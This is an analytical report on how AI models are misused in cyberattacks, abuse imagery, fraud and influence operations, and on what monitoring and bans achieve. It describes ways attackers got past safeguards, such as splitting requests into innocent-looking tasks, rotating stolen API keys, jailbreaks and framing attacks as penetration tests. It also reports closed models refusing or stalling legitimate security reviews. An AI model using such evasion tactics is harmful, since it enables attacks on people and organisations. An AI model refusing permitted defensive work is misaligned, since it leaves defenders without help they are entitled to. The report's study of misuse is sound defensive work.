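Independent training would also continue, though perhaps more slowly. Moonshot would keep its engineers and model designs, and Zhipu could still have its models practise finding security flaws. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of companies that rely on distillation may not last as American developers get better at blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Losing access to closed models would slow these companies a great deal if the security agencies are right that distillation is the core of their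 work, but much less if Ball and Lambert are right.

The shutdown could also change why companies publish weights. Z.ai says it does so partly to win users who might otherwise choose an American service. If its closed competitors were gone, it might find customers without publishing its weights. Developers of uncensored derivatives could then have fewer new models to modify, even if Z.ai's own models kept improving.

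## What monitoring catches and whom restrictions drive away

When someone misuses a closed model, automated filters can block the request, or the model can refuse it. Staff at the company that runs the model can then examine the rest of the account, ban the user, inform the police or the victims, and warn other companies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* adds a last step, using what the company has learned to improve its safeguards. How much this reduces harm depends on how soon the company acts and what the user does next.

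### How companies find misuse

A blocked request can start an investigation. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The researchers wanted to find mutations that would help the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application suggested that they were civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found the covert platform that sent sensitive biology requests to a more permissive model. Dozens of life scientists used it. The platform reached Claude through a service that stored no text, so Anthropic might not have noticed it without the block. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and similar research can help with vaccines.

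Other investigations begin with a tip. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate a probable Russian operation that was writing articles about African politics. OpenAI also warned Anthropic about a Kenyan operation that had reappeared on ChatGPT. Anthropic then found an account using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous.

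Bans can also improve later detection. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and updated its filters to detect the behaviour of the most dangerous users. The 832 were only some of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

Google also disables accounts that misuse its Gemini models. It says it found an attack, probably developed with AI, on a previously unknown software flaw, and that finding it may have prevented a wide-scale attack. Google may have made this discovery without monitoring Gemini, because Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on investigations of break-ins at other companies.

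### How long misuse lasts

Companies seldom say how long misuse of a model went on before they noticed it. Some of the clearest figures concern stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the account holder's expense. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. Their software searched for exposed keys and switched between them, so the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found break-ins at 14 or more. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

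In another case, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Some of their break-ins took only hours, including one in which they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a ban the next day would have come too late for that company, but it could have protected later targets.

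A refusal can prevent harm, but users can often get around it. Anthropic describes an Iranian developer of surveillance software whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

Companies may have more time to stop propaganda. An AI company may see people preparing a campaign, whereas a social network usually sees it only after the posts appear. Anthropic says it stopped a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before the network could build a real audience. But the network had already published at least 8,913 articles, and it may have failed for other reasons. OpenAI traced six posts that a Russia-linked network had generated from one prompt. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, and one with 827 followers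 got 57 views. Having an audience seems to have mattered more than having a model to write the posts, so banning the model's use may prevent less harm than the volume of text suggests.

### What a ban stops

A ban stops only the work that still requires the closed model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the platform was running on the service's own computers with a local model, so the ban ended Claude's help with engineering but did not shut down the platform.

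The table compares that case with four others. The campaign against a Japanese politician comes from OpenAI, and the rest come from Anthropic.

| Operation | Company's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Ban on the consultant's account | The platform kept running on a local model |
| Covert platform for virus researchers | Ban on its accounts and action against the networks that relayed its traffic | The operator returned within days |
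| Alibaba's distillation from Claude | Ban on a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool |
| Guided-rocket project in Yemen | Ban on the team's accounts | The team still had simulation software that works without Claude |
| Smear campaign against a Japanese politician | Refusal to help plan it | The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT |

None of these operations clearly ended when Anthropic acted. But it says it chose these cases because they were notable or novel, not typical. Someone who tried to write a phishing email, lost an account and gave up would be unlikely to appear in such a report. Alibaba also had the resources to maintain thousands of fraudulent accounts, which most individuals do not. Anthropic can now require suspicious users to verify their identity, which may stop a person with one false name more easily than an organisation with many.

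### What companies learn from misuse

Monitoring can produce useful information even when it does not stop misuse. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report named a hashtag, which OpenAI then found on several websites alongside memes attacking Takaichi. The campaign had little effect. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and according to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

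The same user asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger programme to harass critics of the Chinese government. The reports described more than 100 tactics, hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI could not have observed those models, but it learned about them from the reports. Monitored services can therefore reveal something about how unmonitored models are used, as long as people who use both are careless.

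If OpenAI had banned the user in mid-October, it would probably have missed the status report. OpenAI does not say that it left the account open for this reason, but the case illustrates a trade-off. A company that waits to ban a user learns more about them but also continues to help them. Waiting did little harm here, because ChatGPT was only editing text, but it would be much harder to justify if the user were breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

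Some of what companies learn goes out of date quickly. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that a Russian espionage group had targeted, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones, and described the malware the group used. Other defenders can search their systems for that malware, but the group had set up AI agents to rewrite it whenever a security product detected it, so Anthropic's descriptions may soon stop matching. The list of targets is likely to be useful for longer. A drone manufacturer that learns of the group's interest can check its mailboxes for intruders even if the malware has changed.

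### Misusers who look elsewhere

Some sellers of uncensored AI services hope to attract people who are tired of working around mainstream safeguards. One of them sells Luciferus, which Sophos found advertised on August 24, 2026. Markovic reports that the advertisement listed subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, while the service's website charged about $22 to $47. The seller claimed the model was proprietary and had 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

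Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control another computer remotely. It supplied the code, with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so it is unclear whether it worked.

Sophos considers Luciferus more stable than a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude, which can stop working at any time. That stability is a plausible reason for a criminal to switch. An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not how many people subscribed or whether any of them had switched from a mainstream service.

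Like Kriminal, some of these services still depend on mainstream AI. Xanthorox was advertised as a private AI built for malware and phishing, but it combined commercial and open-source tools, according to Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*. Google disabled accounts linked to the abuse.

No case in Anthropic's September report describes a banned user moving to an open-weight model. This is only weak evidence that such moves are rare. Anthropic can notice banned users who return to Claude, and other AI companies can tell it about those who turn up on their services, but nobody can tell it about those who move to a private machine.

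The campaign against Takaichi comes closest to a documented switch from ChatGPT to another tool. OpenAI found that the memes did not appear to come from its models, and one account had labelled most of its cartoons as AI-generated. The wider programme also used local Chinese models. But none of this shows which tool, if any, replaced ChatGPT for planning the campaign.

There is also evidence that open-weight models do not attract everyone who could use them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and make images. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs. The operators had to use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. They could have used Chinese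 open-weight models without a VPN. OpenAI says it does not know why they chose an American service. They may have found it better or more convenient, and either reason would reduce the share of misusers who leave when safeguards become stricter.

Some people move to a weaker model that is still monitored. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters for its stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's least capable models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Switching to weaker models probably reduced the harm, because the researcher got less help and Anthropic could still discover the work. The outcome would have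 been worse if the researcher could have downloaded a model as capable as the ones with filters.

### Defenders who look elsewhere

Safeguards also turn away people with good reasons to ask about attacks. Hugging Face, for example, had to use GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in by agents that OpenAI had been testing.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng notes that Hugging Face saw another advantage in running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The attack records contained passwords and other sensitive data, which did not have to go to an outside company. That advantage would have remained even if no commercial model had refused the requests. So if commercial providers relaxed their refusals, only some of the defenders who now use open-weight models would return.

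Ng concludes that open models increase safety by making defence easier. But one incident shows only that refusals can obstruct a defender, and we can't tell from it how many attackers the same refusals stop.

Ng's own team had a similar problem, which he describes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. The team wanted to check for security flaws in OpenWorker, its free program for having AI models do office tasks. It tried Anthropic's coding tool with the Fable 5 model and OpenAI's with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tool mapped out possible attacks and then refused to continue, while Anthropic's tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, using OpenWorker itself to direct them.

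Ng writes that he cannot think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But the company may not know whose code it is. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit the same files with the same request. A refusal makes sense if it delays that attacker more than it delays Ng's team, but his team quickly found substitutes that an attacker could also use. Ng does not report how many flaws the open models found or whether the closed ones would have found more, so it is uncertain how much the refusals hindered the team. He also has an interest in the comparison because it promotes his own software.

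Ng says several security officers have told him they are frustrated with refusals. Checking defenders' identities in advance could help, but an organisation that has not applied before an attack may not have time to do so during one.

### How defenders' choices help misusers

OpenWorker is an example of software that defenders use and misusers can use too. Ng's team has a good reason to make it reliable at security reviews. Anyone else can download the improved program, connect it to an uncensored model and run it on somebody else's code.

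Attackers already use defenders' tools in this way. Anthropic found that several hacking operations relied on free frameworks such as PentAGI, which automates the search for weaknesses in computer systems, or on programs derived from them. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords with TruffleHog, a tool that security teams use to find passwords left in their own code. These attackers used Claude, but much of this software is also useful with other models.

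A company that pays Z.ai for security work also gives it another reason to keep publishing weights, which misusers can then alter.

Defenders' use of open-weight models also strengthens the political case against restricting them. Ng urges his readers to keep speaking up for these models and thinks supporters have largely won the argument on social media, though not in Washington. A security team that could not get help during an attack makes a more sympathetic case against restrictions than someone who wants an AI without rules. If the team's experience persuades legislators not to restrict open weights, people who misuse the models will keep their access too.

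Nobody has measured how large these effects are. If a handful of defenders switched to GLM-5.2, little would change, since many businesses already use open-weight models. Refusals would matter more if they drove away many skilled security engineers, because those engineers can build the tools attackers find most useful.

### Saxe's case for wide but monitored access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that companies should make their best hacking abilities widely available in closed models and rely on monitoring and rapid response to deal with abuse. Attackers and defenders can use the same abilities, but he says defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain, because a skilled team of attackers can already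 break into any organisation it chooses.

Saxe thinks restrictions on closed models would mainly hold back defenders. Attackers can take open-weight models that are only a few months behind the closed ones, remove the refusals and train them further for hacking. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where specialist teams can watch and block them.

Anthropic's cases contradict that last assumption. The Russian spies, the ShinyHunters criminals and the French-speaking hacktivist all relied heavily on Claude. The hacktivist's case also counts against the claim that attackers have little to gain. Saxe has in mind a skilled team with resources, but the hacktivist was one person who, with AI's help, ran a campaign that would once have required several specialists.

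Wide access would help attackers like these for as long as they escape detection. If all 14 of the hacktivist's break-ins happened during the month on stolen keys, the hacktivist got into a new target about every two days. At that rate, an attacker would have time for about ten break-ins if the company took three weeks to catch them, and one if it took two days. Saxe's proposal could work well if companies usually respond within hours. The few durations Anthropic gives are much longer, although its report focuses on unusually persistent people.

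Refusing a request involves no such delay, which is an argument for keeping at least some refusals. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which have its strictest safeguards against hacking. But attackers may have had too little opportunity to misuse either one, because Fable was generally available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and few people had access to Mythos.

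Other evidence is more favourable to Saxe. Most of the attacks that Anthropic describes used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, and Saxe wants defenders to use AI to fix these weaknesses. Project Glasswing found flaws faster than volunteers could repair them, but a company that scans its own systems can often make the repairs itself, so the obstacle may be an AI model's refusal to help. Saxe also wrote in July that AI had not caused the crisis in computer security that supporters of restrictions seemed to expect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which weakens this part of his case.

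Saxe wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models as well. He accepts that this would give attackers more unmonitored capability, but he says the far greater risk is that democracies will run most of their AI on Chinese models that can execute commands on important servers. He doesn't estimate either risk. The concern is not purely hypothetical, since Hugging Face and Ng's team both ended up using Chinese models for security work. If a closed American model had analysed Hugging Face's records instead of refusing, that would have removed one reason to depend on a Chinese model without giving attackers any new weights.

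## Where misuse has been observed

AI companies publish most of the detailed cases of AI misuse, and they write mainly about their own services. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their logs for an operation and reconstruct weeks of it. When a criminal runs a model on a private machine, no company has a log. Published cases therefore overrepresent closed models by an unknown amount.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 criminals use a monitored service and another 100 run models at home. The service's staff catch 20 of the first group. Those in the second group are discovered only through their own mistakes, and this happens to two of them. Anyone who counted published cases would conclude that criminals preferred the monitored service by ten to one.

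Other kinds of evidence have their own biases. Attackers sometimes leave their files on a server that outsiders can open, but this evidence misses careful attackers. Victims' records usually show what attackers did but not which model they used. People who sell AI tools on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate. Open-model use may be easier to notice for sexual abuse imagery than for hacking, because offenders who make the imagery discuss their tools in communities that investigators can read.

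### Attacks with ARTEX

Some of the best evidence about hackers' choice of model comes from hackers who failed to hide their work. In June 2026 Lawfare described a report by the security firm OALABS Research, which had received a copy of the working files one hacker kept on a computer he had broken into and was using to attack others. He had used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies, and had automated only part of the work. Lawfare thought at the time that open-weight models could not yet run a whole campaign on request, although they already made expert attackers faster.

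A free program called ARTEX has since made automated attacks easier. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, said he meant it for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX directs several AI agents that look for a way in, try it and copy out data. ARTEX is open-source but contains no model, so the user connects either a closed one, such as Claude or GPT, or an open-weight one, such as DeepSeek.

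The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning issued on November 13, dates malicious use of the program to August, a month after its release. Some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others got into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, which the FBI said gave them access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version of the warning reproduced six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins to those systems, so the attackers may have entered far fewer.

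The FBI also reports that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the ARTEX consoles the attackers controlled. It says the attackers chose these models because they are capable enough, cheap, and show no visible guardrails when a user presents an attack as a penetration test.

This is the strongest public evidence that open-weight models have contributed to real attacks, but it does not show that the attackers belonged to the fringe. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open weights, but DeepSeek and other companies also sell access to its models, and the FBI does not say which route the attackers took. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to outside providers, and a low price matters most to someone who pays for each request, so many of the attackers probably paid a company for access. If so, that company could have read their requests and closed their accounts.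 The FBI also does not mention uncensored derivatives, which an attacker does not need if the original model will help when told the work is a test.

Other ARTEX users relied on stolen access to AI models. Amazon found several groups with links to China stealing API keys for these models, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The groups used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys.

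ARTEX's spread is easier to measure than the harm it does. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported that the internet-scanning company Censys had detected 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX installations in early November. *FBI* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) gives a larger figure of 8,427, which counts every exposed console found in scans between June 1 and November 24, including ones that had since disappeared. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and security teams, and the scans miss those that attackers keep on private networks.

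The larger count suggests that removing ARTEX from its original GitHub page achieved little. The developer took it down on October 8, after reports of abuse, and 7,596 of the consoles (90 percent) first appeared after that date. Other people had kept copies and made new versions, and news of the attacks may have attracted people who had not known about it.

On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the agency's warning to automated attacks in general. It says campaigns since at least October have targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It advises defenders to look for rapid bursts of traffic, accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in the labels that programs send when they connect. These signs can identify the attacker's software but not the model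 behind it. The FBI doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't work out from its warnings what share involved open-weight models.

### The rise since September

On September 22, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) dated a marked rise in attacks to September.

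They attribute the rise largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. ARTEX was getting the most attention, and they name five others, including PentAGI. According to Martin, they found that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the frameworks' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attackers gained speed, persistence and lower costs. They can now find a forgotten key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least until someone writes a framework that prioritizes stealth.

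The capability lag matters less for this kind of attack than for finding new flaws. A model a year behind the best ones may still be good enough to test stolen passwords on thousands of accounts. Its price and the host's willingness to serve the attacker matter more. The attacks that the NCSC describes depend on old abilities, so a head start on new ones does little against them.

Breaches appear to have risen sharply in Japan too. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month (under seven a day). Investigators suspect AI was used in many of the cases, but it is not usually possible to tell from a report which model the attacker used. News of the attacks may also have led more companies to check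 their systems and report what they found.

Security companies describe the same trend in stronger terms. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, write of "explosive growth" in successful automated attacks and connect nine incidents at companies that provide tools for AI developers. They work for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks. Their best evidence is a case in which an attacker's logs leaked, so they could compare what the attacker's agents did with what the victim's systems recorded, a comparison few investigators can make.

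The NCSC expects the problem to grow. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* makes projections to 2028, and the headline of its *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* is more cautious, reporting that AI will "highly likely" make hostile actors more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale, but only that attacks on infrastructure could happen by 2028. These forecasts cover attackers' use of AI in general, whether the models are open or closed.

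### The test that GLM-5.3 set

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August tested earlier warnings. The model had nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, so if free access to such a model was going to cause a disaster, some sign of it should have followed.

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on October 6, more than a month after the release, that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a step change in risk. He also thought the people warning about open weights had made a testable prediction that was about to be proved wrong. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, also found no serious attack publicly attributed to the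 model by that date.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) later collected examples of the warnings Lambert meant. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, because attackers would have previously unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software. Anthropic had written only that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Five quiet weeks cannot refute a warning as cautious as Anthropic's. They count more against Wiblin's, though he did not say how soon the disaster would come.

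Lambert's evidence was weak even against the boldest predictions, because five weeks is too short when attacks often become public months after they begin. People had been misusing ARTEX since August, but the FBI did not issue its first warning about it until mid-November. In early October, public reports would have looked much the same whether or not attacks were increasing.

During the rest of October, software makers disclosed critical flaws in widely used products, including GitLab, which programmers use to store code, and the programming language PHP. People began to call the month "Black October". Near the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. On October 25, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand were already asking whether they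 had been wrong.

Five days later Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and reminded readers that he was not a security expert. He doubted "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. But he still thought people would muddle through and fix the most urgent problems.

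He pointed out that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. That is a serious flaw, but a criminal would still have to get the right people to open the page and then find something valuable in their files.

### What October says about open weights

The surge in disclosed flaws is poor evidence of harm from GLM-5.3. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers reported the PHP flaws after defensive audits with closed models from OpenAI and Google. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

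More flaws can still mean more attacks, even if attackers exploit the same share of them. Organisations had recorded over 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. If that share applies to both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 from 2025. The 2026 number may rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

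Attacks have risen, but the NCSC found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the FBI found them using mainly DeepSeek's cheaper models. People had feared that criminals would use GLM-5.3 to build attacks on unknown flaws. Some attackers have probably tried GLM-5.3, since ARTEX can also run on GLM models. Skilled attackers with a new exploit would take longer to detect than people who run a noisy program from an exposed console, so the most dangerous uses of GLM-5.3 may still be undetected.

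The possible causes came too close together for timing to separate them. ARTEX appeared in July, people were misusing it by August, GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August, and the NCSC dates the rise to September. Relying on timing could also have misled people in November, when the FBI's ARTEX warning coincided with a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights and problems at several large American banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked any of these disruptions to ARTEX or even called them cyberattacks.

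The FBI and NCSC support a more modest claim, that open-weight models have made common attacks cheaper. Price matters a great deal to an attacker whose software tries every possible way into hundreds of organisations. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper to run than Opus 4.5. Competition among hosts helps keep such prices low, and hosts can compete only because the weights are public.

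It is harder to say how many of these attacks would have happened without open weights. Some attackers would have used closed models, as the hacker in the OALABS report did, and others would have stolen more keys. But stolen keys run out and companies ban accounts, so attackers who depended on either would probably have to stop more often. The role of uncensored derivatives on private machines may be large or close to zero, and none of this evidence measures it.

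People also disagree about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. In his October 30 post, Lambert describes them as providing balance. Hugging Face, for example, benefited as a defender when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in. But David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because organisations cannot yet trust automated defences to act by themselves. An attacker can let an agent fail repeatedly, while a hospital that lets one change its network settings may not be able to tolerate a single serious mistake.

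Investigators could settle part of this dispute with records they may already have. For each exposed console that an attacker controlled, they could publish which model it used, whether the model ran locally or on a hosted service, and whether anyone had removed its refusals. DeepSeek and other hosts could report how many accounts they had closed for hacking. Even a few hundred such records would show much more about the fringe than the total number of consoles does.

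### What criminals say on forums

Forums show what criminals want before anyone detects an attack. Zilong Lin, who led the 2025 study of uncensored models, also led *Malla*, a 2024 study of 212 malicious services and projects built on language models. The study traced them to eight underlying models and collected 182 prompts for getting past the safeguards of commercial models. Some sellers in this early criminal market used uncensored models, while others sold jailbroken access to mainstream services.

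The models in that study are far out of date, but more recent evidence shows the same mixture. The security company KELA counted three times as many mentions of malicious AI tools on cybercrime forums in 2024 as in 2023, and 52 percent more discussion of jailbreaks. A mention may be an advertisement, a complaint or a joke, so these figures measure interest more than use. The 2025 study found set-up instructions on forums, which suggests that some users were moving towards local models.

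Forums in 2026 carried advertisements for services such as Luciferus and discussions of how easily hackers could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Hackers who jailbreak the unaltered model apparently do not think they need an uncensored derivative.

Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes five ways attackers get access to AI models without an ordinary paid account, which a company could close and which would leave a payment trail. Attackers buy hacking models on underground forums or use websites that take bitcoin and pass requests to another company's model. They also use free services that require no payment or key, search published code for leaked keys, and find other people's private AI servers that have no password.

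In at least four of the five methods Intezer lists, the model runs on someone else's computer. Intezer set out to describe how attackers obtain access from others, so its list leaves out anyone who downloads a model. Still, the list shows that criminals can avoid monitored accounts without running their own models. For example, an exposed private server may hold an open-weight model and keep no useful logs, which gives the attacker most of the privacy of running a model on their own hardware without having to own any that is suitable.

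Forum evidence is biased toward beginners, and collecting more listings would not remove that bias. Beginners ask the most questions, and successful groups have little reason to explain their methods to strangers. Forum posts can therefore show which tools are easy to find and popular with newcomers, but they may not show what the most capable attackers use.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The evidence that open-weight models are misused is stronger for images of child sexual abuse than for hacking. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. Users of such forums favoured open image models, which they could run offline and adapt.

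The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better tools are the most likely explanation for the increase, but the count also depends on where analysts look and how much time they have. The count doesn't show which model made each video.

*A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the role of open models. Rebecca Portnoff, an expert on AI and child safety, told Bloomberg that offenders now use more than 500 open models for this purpose, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. Bloomberg also found dark-web communities with hundreds of thousands of members. Many of the models may be slight variations on one another, so their number is a poor measure of how many offenders or images there are. But investigators have found offenders with these models, whereas the evidence for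 most other uses of the fringe is indirect.

Reports of AI-related abuse material to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025, but most of this increase is weak evidence of what people generated, with open or closed models. Tangermann's article, which cites the figures, presents the reports as instances of AI-generated material. However, Bloomberg had reported in January 2026 that Amazon filed the great majority of the 2025 reports after finding abuse material in data it had collected to train models.

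The Grok scandal of early 2026 shows how much harm a mainstream service can do when its safeguards are weak. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers images that were sexualised but not necessarily illegal, so it is not comparable with the IWF's figures.

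Grok required no installation, and users could post the resulting image as a reply to the person in the photograph. A private image model gives an offender more control, but few people would install one just to humiliate a stranger. By removing that effort, X probably drew in many people who would never have used fringe tools. Mainstream safeguards are best suited to preventing this kind of casual misuse.

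The scandal also shows an advantage of a service with an operator. Journalists and regulators could see the images and knew which company to pressure. In January, X limited image generation to paying users and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Tangermann reports that abuse imagery made with the company's models remained a problem in October, and that the company faced a proposed class action. The company acted slowly and its measures were incomplete, but nobody could have applied even those measures to copies of an open model on private computers.

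Some offenders combine tools. In January the IWF found sexual images of young girls on a dark-web forum, where a user claimed to have made them with Grok. The user then used another company's AI tool to produce more extreme material. The case shows how a mainstream image generator can supply material for worse abuse with another tool, but the IWF did not identify the second tool, which may also have been a mainstream one.

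### Fraud and influence operations

Most detailed evidence about fraud concerns closed models. The deceptive dating apps that used Claude are one example, and they came to light because Anthropic could examine the accounts. Amazon also found attackers using ARTEX against cryptocurrency exchanges, where they inserted fake video into live identity checks. Greig doesn't name the model that made the video. An exchange may not be able to tell from its recording of a fake face whether the software ran on a commercial service or on the criminal's own machine.

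The evidence on influence operations has the same gap. The published cases mostly involve ChatGPT or Claude, and the evidence of local models comes mainly from status reports that a Chinese operator pasted into ChatGPT. Without them, OpenAI might have taken ChatGPT for the main tool in an operation that also used several others. Even when it is clear which kind of model was used, the effect is often small or unknown, as with the campaign against Takaichi.

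### Biological misuse

There is very little evidence of biological misuse. The most detailed public cases involve the scientists whose virus research Anthropic investigated, and none involves an attack. These cases show that some people look for a more permissive model after one refuses their request, but not that AI enabled anyone to cause an outbreak.

There is even less evidence about misuse of open-weight models. A person planning an attack with a local model would leave no requests for a company to find, and police might learn of the plan only when the person bought materials or told someone. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. It is somewhat better evidence that nobody has succeeded on a large scale, because a serious outbreak would be hard to miss, though its origin might remain uncertain.

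Biological harm also differs from hacking in that past cases are a poor guide to future risk. Thousands of failed break-ins can reveal a trend before the worst attack happens. A single successful biological attack could do more damage than all of them, and it might be the first case observed. Laboratory studies and tests of models are more informative about this risk than incident counts, but they measure what a model could help with rather than what people have done.

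### Harms and the evidence for each tier

The confidence ratings below concern whether each tier has contributed to actual harm, not how serious that harm could become.

| Harm | Where observed | How anyone knows | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using closed models | Ordinary accounts, stolen keys and resellers | Company logs and attackers' own files | High |
| Cyberattacks using open-weight models | Mainly DeepSeek models, probably often on commercial hosts | Attackers' ARTEX consoles and the NCSC's account | High that they contributed, low on their share |
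| Cyberattacks using uncensored derivatives | Criminal forums | Advertisements and discussions | Low |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Open image models and Grok | Offenders' forums, the IWF's analysts and images on X | High for both tiers |
| Sexualised images of real adults | Grok and adapted open image models | Public posts and model-sharing sites | High |
| Fraud | Closed models, and deepfake tools of unknown origin | Company logs and Amazon's investigation | High for closed models, low for the fringe |
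| Influence operations | Closed models and some local Chinese models | Company logs and one operator's reports | High that people used them, low that they changed opinions |
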